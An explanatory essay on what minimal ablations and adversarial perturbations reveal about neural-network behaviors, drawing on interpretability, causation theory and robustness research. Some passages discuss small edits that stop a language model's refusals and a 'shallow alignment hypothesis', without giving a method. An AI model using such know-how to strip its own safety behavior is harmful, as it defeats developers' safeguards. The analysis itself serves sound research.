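# What a minimal intervention that breaks a behavior does and does not prove about it

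## The inference from a small break to a shallow behavior

Researchers often study neural networks and brains by altering an input or an internal part and seeing which behaviors stop. A minimal intervention is the smallest change found, on a stated measure of size, that stops a given behavior. Some of these changes are tiny. Altering a few pixels can make an image classifier mislabel a picture, and deleting one weight out of billions can reduce a language model's output to nonsense. Such findings can lead researchers to conclude that a behavior so easy to destroy must have been shallow.

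The experiments come from image recognition, neuroscience, and mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behavior. The conclusion matters to developers. If a small edit stops a language model from refusing dangerous requests, they want to know whether the refusal was a shallow addition or the edit happened to change something that a well-built behavior also needs.

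### The missing premise

In its simplest form the argument runs:

1. Change C is small.
2. Change C stops behavior X.
3. Therefore X is shallow.

The premises give only the size of a change and its effect, but the conclusion is that the behavior is shallow. The argument needs another premise to be valid, such as "any behavior that a change of this size can stop is shallow". That premise is a claim about how the system works, and it is clearly false for some systems.

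A computer chip is a good test because engineers know how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated the processor of an early Atari game console and deleted its 3,510 transistors one at a time, checking after each deletion whether the chip would still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Deleting any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and deleting any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the remaining 385 deletions stopped only one or two games, so a naive experimenter could have concluded that the chip had a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call such a finding grossly misleading, because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as addition, that only some of the games need.

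Losing one transistor out of 3,510 is a small change, but it could stop any of the games. It would presumably also stop a ten-line program that relied on the same adder. We can therefore infer almost nothing about how elaborate a program was from the size of the break.

If "shallow" just means "a change of this size can stop it", the extra premise is true by definition, but the conclusion then only repeats the experimental result. Under any other definition, the premise needs its own evidence.

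### Four meanings of "shallow"

Writers use the word for at least four properties, and each calls for a different test.

| Meaning | Claim about the behavior | What would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fragile | Small changes of a stated kind stop it | Search for the smallest such change, and count how many changes of that size work |
| Localized | A small share of the system's parts produces it | Keep only those parts and see whether the behavior survives |
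| Computationally simple | A short or crude procedure produces it | Put a simple rule in its place and compare the two on new inputs |
| Laid over intact abilities | The system's other abilities persist without it | Remove the behavior, then test the other abilities |

A radio goes silent when its fuse blows. The radio is fragile to losing its fuse, though it may have survived years of being dropped and would keep playing without its dial light. The aerial, tuner, amplifier and loudspeaker all help produce the music, so it is not localized in the fuse. The fuse has a simple job, which is to carry current until there is too much of it, but producing the music is complicated, because the radio has to pick one station out of many signals and recover the sound from it.

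The fourth meaning is the easiest to misapply here. A blown fuse leaves a radio's tuner and amplifier undamaged, and a new fuse brings the music back, but playing music is still the radio's main function rather than a layer on top of it. A parental lock that blocks certain stations is such a layer, because the radio can still receive them. Testing reception with the lock disconnected establishes this, since the radio then plays the blocked stations.

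Refusal in language models raises the same issue. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, sets out a "shallow alignment hypothesis" that some kinds of training done after a model's main training change its refusals more readily than its broader knowledge and reasoning. This hypothesis is about which abilities the training leaves intact. The survey accepts that researchers have tied refusal to localized components in particular model families, but says this does not make safety as a whole "merely an appended filter". This seems right, because a localized refusal mechanism might still depend on much of the model's general understanding to recognize a dangerous request.

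### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation whose adjustable numbers, the weights, are set during training. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier ones. In an image classifier, the inputs are pixel values, and the final layer gives a score for each possible label.

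Most current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this design in terms suited to analyzing its parts. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer of ordinary neurons, often called an MLP. An attention layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head copies information from some positions in the text to others.

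Attention heads and feed-forward layers add to the vector at a position rather than overwriting it. Every later part of the model takes its input from the running total, called the residual stream. At the end, the model converts the residual stream into logits, one raw score for each token that could come next. The logit margin is the right token's logit minus that of its strongest rival. When the margin falls to zero, the model's top choice changes.

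### Three ways to remove a part

Ablating a component means replacing its output and letting the rest of the network run as usual. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over some set of inputs, and resample ablation with the component's output on a different, randomly chosen input.

Zero ablation and mean ablation can give different results. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on the current text. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. A head that added the same vector on every text could look vital under zero ablation and irrelevant under mean ablation. For this reason, the study treats a large effect from zero ablation only as evidence that the model depends on the head "under complete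 removal".

The replacement value can also do damage of its own. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish deletion, where the network loses information about the input, from what they call spoofing, where the inserted value gives later parts of the network false information or puts them in a state that never arose in training. To separate the two, they searched for the constant replacement value that did the least harm. A constant carries no information about the particular input, so if zeros, averages or resampled values do more harm than this constant, the extra harm must come from spoofing.

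They tried this on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the least harmful constant did 11 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 33 percent as much as mean ablation, and 18 percent as much as resampling. In that setting, most of a typical component's apparent importance came from what the experimenters had put in its place.

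The choice between zero and mean ablation matters less in other cases. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the effect of removing the five heads in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of school mathematics problems. Scores on a separate arithmetic test fell by about 60 points under zero ablation and 55 under mean ablation, while general ability fell by about one point either way. Removing five random heads left arithmetic scores roughly unchanged. This is decent evidence that arithmetic depends heavily on a few heads that matter little for other abilities. It doesn't show whether those heads perform the arithmetic, or whether the procedure is simple.

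### Two senses of "sufficient"

A sufficiency result is a finding that a given change is enough to break a behavior. For example, blowing a radio's fuse is enough to silence the radio, which suggests that the radio needed the fuse, at least in that setting. Showing that the fuse is enough to produce the sound would take a different experiment.

Geneticists define necessity and sufficiency separately. As Anderson and Sternberg (2019) explain in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, a gene is necessary for a process if disabling the gene prevents the process. It is sufficient if boosting the gene, or switching it on where it is normally off, makes the process occur in excess or out of place. They illustrate a related distinction with a car, which stops without either gasoline or an accelerator pedal, but goes faster only when the pedal is pressed harder. Removing a part cannot show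 whether it steers the process or merely permits it, as gasoline and a fuse do.

The biologist Yuri Lazebnik made fun of this mistake in 2002 by imagining biologists studying a radio. In Mapping Ignorance's retelling, *Biologists can´t understand biology*, a lucky researcher finds a wire whose removal stops the music, names the object at the end of it the Most Important Component, and founds a research field.

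Even the result of a successful test of production holds only under certain conditions. In the Transmitter essay *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study…*, Grace Lindsay considers a brainstem structure that neuroscientists have called necessary and sufficient for mouse cries, though the mouse also needs lungs and vocal cords. Less trivially, the effect of activating one brain area depends on the state of the circuits downstream, which the experimenter usually has not measured.

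Interpretability researchers can run both tests with activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model completes one prompt correctly, and a second prompt changes a key fact so that the model no longer gives that answer. Copying activations from the second run into the first tests which parts of the model are necessary to maintain the behavior, and copying in the other direction tests which are sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that neither result implies the other, and that both hold only for the kinds of prompts tested.

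A stricter test removes everything except the proposed parts. *Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a protein model, zeroes every component outside a chosen subset and checks whether the behavior remains. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, ran both a removal test and a keep-only test on a small transformer with 46,080 components, counting individual feed-forward neurons and individual channels of attention heads. For the removal test, Oskin ranked components by how much each added to the predicted token's logit and removed them from the top until the prediction changed, which took a median of 13 components. For the keep-only test, Oskin searched for a small set that could still produce the token with every other component at that position set to zero, and the median set had eight components.

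When Oskin kept only the eight components that contributed most, they reproduced the token on only 7 percent of predictions, and eight random components never did in 115 attempts. The sets that succeeded were not unique, since searches from two different starting points found sets with no components in common about a fifth of the time. These sets are also sufficient only in a limited sense, because the model still computed normally at every other position in the text, and the attention channels in a set could use those results.

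### Robustness and the size of a change

Robustness is persistence under a stated class of changes. The word has no definite meaning without that class, because something can withstand one change and not another, as when a radio survives a fall but not a blown fuse. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark for image classifiers, first fixes a set of allowed changes, called the perturbation class. It then defines robust accuracy as the fraction of images that the classifier labels correctly under every change in the set.

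That is a worst-case standard, because a single successful change counts as failure for that image. An average-case standard measures how often the behavior survives a change drawn at random from the class. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), the average is often easy to estimate from a few hundred or a few thousand samples, while the exact worst case is usually infeasible to compute. The two standards can give very different results. If the class is "remove any five heads from Llama-3.1-8B", arithmetic looks robust when one picks the heads at random and fragile when one picks them to disrupt arithmetic.

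The class also needs a measure of size, and two measures matter most. Write a change as a vector δ, with one entry for each pixel or weight that could have changed. The count measure, written L0, is the number of entries that are not zero. Euclidean length, written L2, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²)

Suppose a gray image has 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Turning one black pixel white is a change with a count of 1 and a Euclidean length of 1. Brightening every pixel by 0.01 has a count of 10,000 but the same length. This one-pixel change is therefore tiny by count, but by length it is as large as a faint adjustment to the whole picture.

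The number of changes also depends on the unit being counted. In a transformer the size of Oskin's, with vectors of 768 numbers and twelve heads per layer, a single attention head contains 196,608 weights, so removing it can be counted as one change or as nearly two hundred thousand.

Robustness also varies with the amount of change allowed. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recommend plotting accuracy against the size of the change, because the curves for two models can cross. When they moved away from the usual size limit on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 17 defended classifiers shifted by at least five places in the ranking that measures changes by Euclidean length. They also warn that a model that withstands slight changes across the whole image may be much weaker against changes to a few pixels.

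The method searches for the smallest change that causes an error on each image, but such a search can only set an upper limit on the size of that change. If the smallest attack found so far changes five pixels, a four-pixel attack may still exist unless a proof or an exhaustive search has ruled it out.

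## What follows logically when removing one part breaks a behavior

Suppose an experimenter removes one part of a system and a behavior stops. Philosophers have a precise way to describe this kind of result, and David Lewis made it the basis of a theory of causation in 1973. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains, one event causally depends on another if it would happen if the other happened, and would not happen if the other didn't. When both events did happen, the first condition is already met, so the only remaining question is whether the effect would have been missing without the cause.

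We can rarely tell what would have happened if a historical event had been different, because we cannot rerun history. But we can rerun a neural network on the same input with one component changed. Lewis also held that, in such comparisons, everything should stay as it was until about the moment of the change, and whatever comes later should follow from it. An ordinary ablation works the same way, since earlier layers compute what they did before and later layers respond to the altered value. Ablation therefore directly tests counterfactual dependence. However, an effect need not depend on each of its causes, and even if C depends on B and B depends on A, C may not depend on A.

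### Causes that no single removal reveals

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considers a man facing a firing squad who takes two bullets through the heart at once. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so his death depends on the pair but on neither bullet individually. This is called overdetermination. Several causes are present and each is enough for the effect, so removing only one reveals none of them.

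Preemption is similar, except that one cause keeps the other from acting. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) describes a trainee assassin who shoots a victim while a supervisor stands by, ready to fire if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee's shot kills the victim, who would have died even without it.

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that both patterns can arise in neural networks. In one of Mueller's illustrations, two neurons each raise the activation of a later neuron, and either one alone is enough to bring it near its maximum. As a made-up numerical example, let the later neuron's activation be 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is its total input. This function rises from 0 to 1 and flattens out at both ends. Suppose x is −4 when both earlier neurons are inactive, and each adds 8 when active. The activation is then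 0.99999 with both neurons active, 0.982 with one, and 0.018 with neither, so it drops substantially only when both are removed.

Mueller concedes that nobody had yet found this kind of overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push toward the same answer, their contributions usually add up, so each removal has a measurable effect. The known cases involve preemption, such as backup heads, which are attention heads that matter much more once another head is removed. But an experimenter who records only whether the answer changed can miss additive contributions too. Suppose the logit margin is 3 and two heads contribute 2 each. Removing one head leaves a margin of 1, so the model still gives the right answer. Removing both lowers the margin to −1, and the model gets the answer wrong.

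A list of the parts whose single removal stops a behavior therefore includes only parts without backups, and it may leave out much of what produces the behavior. Testing combinations would find the missing parts, but there are too many to test. Oskin's small transformer, with its 46,080 components, has more than a billion pairs and about 16 trillion triples. Mueller suggests also switching components on where they are normally inactive, to see whether the behavior appears. In the two-neuron example, that test would identify both neurons, because either one alone is enough to drive the later neuron close to its maximum.

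### Dependence along a chain

Hitchcock also discusses a case he credits to the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have survived without ducking. But the hiker's survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not transitive, meaning that C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A.

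Lewis nonetheless counted the boulder as a cause of the survival, because he defined causation as a chain of dependences. He had good reason to define it this way, because chains explain why the trainee's shot caused the death. The bullet in flight depends on the shot, and the death depends on the bullet because the supervisor has by then held fire. Hitchcock gets the same verdict without chains, by asking what would have happened if the trainee had not fired and the supervisor had still held fire. The dispute over the word "cause" matters little here, because an ablation measures dependence, and both sides agree that the last event in a chain may not depend on the first even when each event depends on the one before it.

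Mueller expects it to fail often in neural networks. A neuron is usually one of many inputs to the next, and there are many routes around any neuron in between. The exception would be a bottleneck that every path from A to C passes through.

Researchers who count only the parts with a clear effect on the output can take a behavior to be simpler than it is, as one of Mueller's experiments shows. An earlier study had traced how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists, keeping only components that affected the final output. It found a feature (a pattern of activity that a helper network isolates) that promoted the next number, but nothing that fed into that feature. Mueller repeated the search, this time looking for what affected the feature's activation, and found several stages of precursors, including features for particular numbers, then for sequences of numbers, and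 then for increasing sequences.

### Causes and their surroundings

Even when a behavior clearly depends on the removed part, it also depends on other conditions. Mackie's main example is a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. The fire also needed flammable material nearby and no working sprinkler. Together, these conditions were enough to cause the fire, but the house could have caught fire in other ways. Mackie calls the short circuit an INUS condition, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a combination that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

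In symbols, the outcome P occurs exactly when

(A and X) or Y

where A is the short circuit, X is the rest of the combination, and Y stands for all the other combinations that would start a fire. Now let A be a component and P a behavior. If removing A stops P, then X must have been in place and Y must have been absent. The result is as much about the missing alternative as about A. With a working alternative, the same component doing the same job would have seemed unimportant.

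Even a very small network can have many alternative ways to produce a behavior. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They enumerated its subnetworks and found 85 that each reproduced the behavior perfectly. These subnetworks must overlap heavily, because the network has only six hidden neurons. If all 85 shared a neuron, losing it would disable every one of them, so having 85 subnetworks doesn't mean the network could survive 84 breaks.

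Removing parts stops a behavior when the removal takes at least one part from every set that could produce the behavior, provided that the leftover parts never interfere with one another. A minimal cut set is a set of parts whose removal stops the behavior, but only if all of them are removed. If either of two bullets would kill someone, the two bullets form such a set, because preventing the death means stopping both.

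Minimal cut sets closely resemble causes as defined by Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*. A set of factors is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The factors and the outcome both occurred.
2. Changing the factors, while holding some chosen set of other variables at the values they actually had, would have prevented the outcome.
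3. No smaller set of the factors meets both conditions above.

Holding other variables fixed deals with preemption, where a backup would have produced the same effect if the actual cause had been absent. Suppose a trainee shoots and kills someone, and a supervisor would have done so if the trainee hadn't fired. If we hold the supervisor's inaction fixed, the victim's death depends on the trainee's shot. An experimenter can do something similar in a network by ablating a component while keeping its backup at its original activation.

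Halpern applies the definition to a forest fire in which lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. If the fire needed both, each is a cause by itself. If either was enough, the two together are the cause and each is only "part of a cause". Earlier versions of the definition counted each as a full cause in both situations, because they allowed the lightning to be tested with the match removed, even though the arsonist did drop it. The newer version makes the distinction needed here, between parts that a behavior needs and parts that another part can replace.

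### Four designs and their smallest breaks

Compare four systems that give the same correct answer:

- **A single chain** computes the answer in ten steps, with one part for each step.
- **A single lookup** reads the answer from a stored table, using one part.
- **Voting chains** are five copies of the ten-step chain. The system gives the right answer if at least three copies do.
- **Spare lookups** are five copies of the lookup, any one of which is enough.

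This comparison assumes that removing any part makes its copy fail, and that the equipment that counts votes or passes on the answer cannot be removed. The single chain needs all ten of its parts, so removing any one breaks it. The single lookup has only one part, and removing it breaks the lookup. Breaking the voting chains requires removing one part from each of three copies. The spare lookups fail only when all five are removed.

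| Design | Parts in total | Smallest break | Breaks of that size | Smallest set that suffices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single chain | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Single lookup | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Voting chains | 50 | 3 | 10,000 | 30 |
| Spare lookups | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The single chain and the single lookup are equally easy to break, though one does ten times as much computing. The spare lookups are the hardest to break and among the simplest. For n copies of a k-step chain, at least m of which must work, the smallest break is

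n − m + 1

and the number of steps, k, does not appear. The steps affect how many ways there are to make a break of that size. There are ten ways to choose three of the five voting chains and ten parts to choose from in each, giving 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000 breaks. A longer computation without spares has more places to fail, so a small break is, if anything, easier to find in an elaborate mechanism than in a crude one.

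The last column of the table gives the result an ideal keep-only test would produce, which is m × k in general. This result does depend on the number of steps. But ten indispensable parts need not be ten successive steps, since they could all work in parallel on different pieces of the problem.

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* offers a way to grade a part's importance when it has spares. Using one of the earlier definitions of a cause, it sets the part's degree of responsibility at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that part. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In the four designs, each part's responsibility is 1, 1, 1/3 and 1/5 respectively, which is one divided by the smallest number of parts whose removal breaks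 the behavior.

These numbers depend heavily on what the experimenter can remove. One removal breaks the voting chains if the experimenter can remove the vote counter, or if all five copies of a step sit in one layer and the experimenter can remove whole layers. Redundancy among parts also gives little protection against a misleading input, because five identical copies will make the same mistake on it.

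### Parts that carry content and parts that permit it

Removing either a radio's fuse or its tuner stops the music, but varying them has different effects. The tuner has many settings, each for a different station, whereas the fuse either conducts or doesn't. Lewis's later theory of causation used a similar idea, which he called influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one event influences another if a range of small changes to the first would have altered whether, when or how the second happened.

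The philosopher James Woodward calls a related property causal specificity. *Measuring causal specificity* (Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, 2015) measures it with information theory and shows that it has a definite value only when the probability of each state of the cause is specified. Mutual information, for example, is the number of bits that the state of one thing reveals about another. A tuner that is equally likely to be on any of four stations carries 2 bits about what is playing, but it carries none if the listener never changes the station. A fuse carries 1 bit about whether the radio is playing if it is blown half the time, and about 0.08 bits if it is blown 1 percent of the time.

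Removing a part compares only two states, present and absent, so it cannot distinguish a part that controls what a system does from one that merely lets it work. Substituting other values for the part's usual one distinguishes them better. Mueller gives the example of a model that continues "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". If copying a component's activation from the plural sentence into the singular one moves the model toward "are", the component carries information about whether the subject is singular or plural. If removing the component garbles all text but no copied value changes the verb, it probably just permits the behavior, unless other components carry the same information.

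Biologists make a similar distinction between instructive causes, which determine what a developing tissue becomes, and permissive causes, which let development go ahead. There is no agreed measure of the difference. Bourrat (2019), in *On Calcott's permissive and instructive cause distinction*, criticizes one proposal for relying too much on a single aspect of Woodward's specificity. Specificity can mean fine-grained influence, but it can also mean that a cause has few other effects. A fuse that protects only a radio's loudspeaker is specific in the second sense because it affects only the sound, but it doesn't influence which station is playing.

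Woodward treats stability as a separate matter. A causal relation is stable to the extent that it still holds when background conditions change. The single lookup's answer always depends on its one part, but the spare lookups' answer depends on a given copy only after the other four have been removed. An experimenter could tell which kind of dependence they had found by repeating the ablation on different inputs and with other components already removed.

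### What a break establishes

Breaking a behavior by removing a part proves that nothing guarantees the behavior against that change. By the worst-case standard, the behavior is therefore not robust to any class of perturbations that includes the removal. The removal also shows that the intact part made a difference, given the input and the state of everything else, because nothing else fully made up for its loss. Strictly speaking, the difference came from swapping the part's normal output for whatever the experimenter put in its place. If the replacement did active harm, as Li and Janson found replacements often do, the result is weaker evidence that the behavior needed the part.

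A selective break, which stops one behavior and spares others, supports more conclusions than a break alone. For example, it shows that the five arithmetic heads in Llama-3.1-8B were not keeping the whole model running, as a power supply would. Selectivity is also relevant to whether a behavior is "shallow" in the sense of being laid over intact abilities, because it shows that the abilities tested can persist without the behavior.

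When removing a part breaks one behavior and spares others, the result is much weaker evidence about the part's job than about whether the behavior needs the part. Jonas and Kording's supposed "Donkey Kong transistor" did nothing specific to Donkey Kong. The spared behaviors may also have used the part. Suppose a model uses head A for both arithmetic and translation, but head B can replace A for translation. Removing A then stops arithmetic but not translation, even though the intact model used A for both.

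Removing a component can seem to damage performance on one set of problems selectively just because that set is harder. If the removal cuts every logit margin by 2, the model will fail on problems where its margin was 1 and succeed where it was 5, even though the component contributed equally to both. Measuring the fall in margin on each set, instead of counting wrong answers, would reveal this. Finding a different component whose removal breaks the easier problems but spares the harder ones would show that difficulty alone can't explain both results.

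## Distance to the nearest failure and frequency of failure

When a classifier labels an image correctly, we can measure how robust that label is by the distance to the nearest error, which is the worst case, or by how often a random change to the image causes an error, which is the average case. Images have thousands of dimensions, one for each pixel value, and in such spaces an error can be very close to an image even when errors around it are very rare.

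### The distance formula

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) begins with a linear classifier. The classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and picks one of two labels depending on whether the sum exceeds a threshold. Images whose sum equals the threshold form a flat boundary between the two labels.

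Suppose we add Gaussian noise to a correctly labeled image at distance d from the boundary. Each pixel value changes by an independent random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If the noise doesn't change the right label, a noisy copy is an error exactly when it lands across the boundary.

Noise that runs parallel to the boundary never crosses it, so only the part pointing straight at the boundary matters. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so this part is a single bell-curve number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The copy crosses the boundary when this number exceeds d. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a bell-curve number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. The error rate is then

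μ = Φ(−d/σ)

and solving for the distance gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. It is negative for error rates below one half, which makes d positive.

Suppose the classifier mislabels 1 percent of noisy copies at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away. Noise across n pixel values has a typical length of σ√n, because its squared length is a sum of n terms that average σ². A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the typical length is 5.54. The classifier correctly labels about 99 percent of copies with random noise of that length, yet it has an error about 24 times nearer. In three dimensions, the typical length would be only 0.17, and the nearest error would be farther away than that.

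The distance to the nearest error grows very slowly as errors become rarer. At σ = 0.1, the nearest error is 0.48 away when the error rate is one in a million, and 0.60 away when it is one in a billion. Reducing the error rate from 1 percent to one in a billion less than triples the distance. Ford and colleagues calculate that even at σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the nearest error to be more than 5 away.

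The formula requires only that the boundary be roughly flat near the image, which can be true of an elaborate computation as well as a simple one like a linear classifier. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves, under mild assumptions, that image networks with random weights also have small breaks, at a distance proportional to the input's length divided by √n. These networks are untrained, so their small breaks can't be a sign of bad learning.

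### How closely real networks follow the formula

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on neural networks, whose boundaries can curve. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network mislabeled 1 percent of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest mislabeled image with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the test image in the direction that most increases the network's error. If the boundary were flat, the distance would be 2.33σ.

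They ran this test on classifiers for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Some classifiers had ordinary training, some were trained on noisy images, and one CIFAR-10 classifier had adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. The results for most test images were close to the prediction.

Two images illustrate how accurately the formula predicts the distance to the nearest error. For one from CIFAR-10, the reported prediction was 0.081 and the search found an error at 0.159. (The error rate given for that image, 0.21 percent at σ = 0.04, implies a prediction of 0.115 instead.) For a panda from ImageNet, the prediction was 0.246 and the search found an error at 0.189. The typical noise lengths were much larger, at 2.22 and 31.4 respectively, so the predictions were on the right scale even though the reported one for the CIFAR-10 image was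 off by about a factor of two.

The panda figures cover only images that the network misclassified as a miniature poodle. When the search allowed any wrong label, it found an error at a distance of 0.024, where the network classified the panda as an indri, a kind of lemur. This doesn't contradict the prediction, which used only the rate of poodle errors. But an experimenter who searched only for poodle errors would have overestimated the distance to the nearest error about eightfold.

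The adversarially trained network deviated most from the formula, with errors farther away than its error rate in noise predicted. The search stopped at a distance of 1, so the real deviation may have been larger. Adversarial training and training on noise both increased the distance to errors and the amount of noise the network could tolerate, but adversarial training had the larger effect on distance and training on noise had the larger effect on tolerance.

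Adversarial training made one classifier of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, robust to small changes in every pixel. The smallest change that broke it was larger than for an ordinary network, but it failed more often in two kinds of random noise. Its accuracy in Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3 was 78.2 percent, against 96.9 percent for the ordinary network. In noise that blacked out random pixels, its accuracy was 27.5 percent, against 81.4 percent. The classifier seems to have learned to round each pixel toward black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones.

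### Noisy copies and the clean image

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result for error regions of any shape. If a fraction μ of noisy copies are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This is the same expression as before, but here it is an upper limit on the median distance to an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit, so no other shape with the same error rate gives a larger median distance.

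Ford and colleagues took 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and searched for the error nearest to each copy. In all five networks, the distance to that error was already close to the maximum possible given the network's error rate in noise. By this measure, adversarial training helped mainly by lowering that error rate.

The limit applies to typical noisy copies, not to the clean image. Suppose a classifier is right about everything within 5.71 of the clean image and wrong about everything farther away. At σ = 0.1, noise lengths are so close to 5.54 that only about 1 percent of noisy copies are errors. The median noisy copy is about 0.17 from an error, within the limit of 0.23, while the clean image is 5.71 from one. Another classifier with the same error rate could have a tiny pocket of errors right beside the clean image, where noisy copies would almost never land. The error rate alone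 therefore allows the clean image's nearest error to be almost anywhere from 0 to 5.71 away. Experiments on networks show that it tends to be near 0.23.

Some theorists have tried to prove that clean images must also have errors close by. One such theorem puts the chance that an image is mislabeled, or has an error within distance ε, at no less than

1 − U·e^(−πε²)/(2πε)

where U is the highest probability density that images of its class reach anywhere in the space. This is informative only if each class is spread widely enough to keep U small. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, estimated how much space real classes occupy, using pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes. The classes were so concentrated that the guaranteed chance came out below zero, which is no guarantee at all.

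They nevertheless found that higher-resolution images were easier to attack, as measured by the average squared change per pixel value, and they leave the cause open. Fooling one undefended classifier on 90 percent of seed images took an average squared change ten times smaller at 400 × 400 pixels than at 64 × 64. But the larger images were harder to attack as measured by the Euclidean length of the change, which rose from about 0.15 to 0.29 because they have 39 times as many values.

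Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a different geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They sampled images that a CIFAR-10 network confidently assigned to a class and found that these varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied in only 10 to 20. A region that extends in nearly every dimension passes close to almost any image. Across 18 networks, those with higher-dimensional regions were less robust and had shorter distances to errors. This correlation doesn't establish the cause. But if the explanation is right, small changes cause errors largely because of how a network labels the vast number of images that look like nothing, so these errors are poor evidence about how it recognizes a real object such as a cat.

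### Upper and lower bounds

A successful attack gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest change that breaks the behavior, and a failed attack proves nothing. A certificate, which is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the output, gives a lower bound. We know the exact size only when the two bounds meet.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) computed upper and lower bounds on the distance to the nearest error for a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They defined distance as the largest change to any one pixel. Starting from the result of a strong attack, they repeatedly ran a program that either proves there is no error within a given distance or finds one, until the bounds were within 0.001 of each other. The program finished in 38 of 90 cases. In those, the attack's average distance was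 0.042 and the average true minimum was 0.038. But in many individual cases the true minimum was 30 or 40 percent smaller than the attack's result, because the attack had stopped at a local minimum.

In 35 cases that finished for both this network and an adversarially trained version, the average true minimum distance to a failure rose from 0.039 to 0.165 with adversarial training, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can overturn that result for those cases, though the networks were tiny.

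The gap between the certified lower bound and the attack's upper bound is often wider. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports upper bounds 1.5 to 5 times the lower bounds, for ten digit images and networks with ordinary or adversarial training. The smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification could be anywhere between the two bounds.

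Upper bounds also depend on the software. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 attack implementations in *AttackBench*, scoring each by how close it came to the smallest breaks any of them found. None scored 100 percent. One attack scored 90.9 percent with its original code and 26 percent in another software library, where it restarted five times by default and used up its allotted computation. A researcher who used the second version would have thought the same classifiers were much more robust.

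The distance formula can also provide a guarantee. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a classifier that labels an image by taking a vote among noisy copies of it. With two labels, if a fraction p of the copies receive the winning label, no change to the image shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the outcome. For p = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, that distance is again 0.23. The guarantee covers only the vote, and the underlying classifier may have errors much closer to the image.

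### The effort of searching

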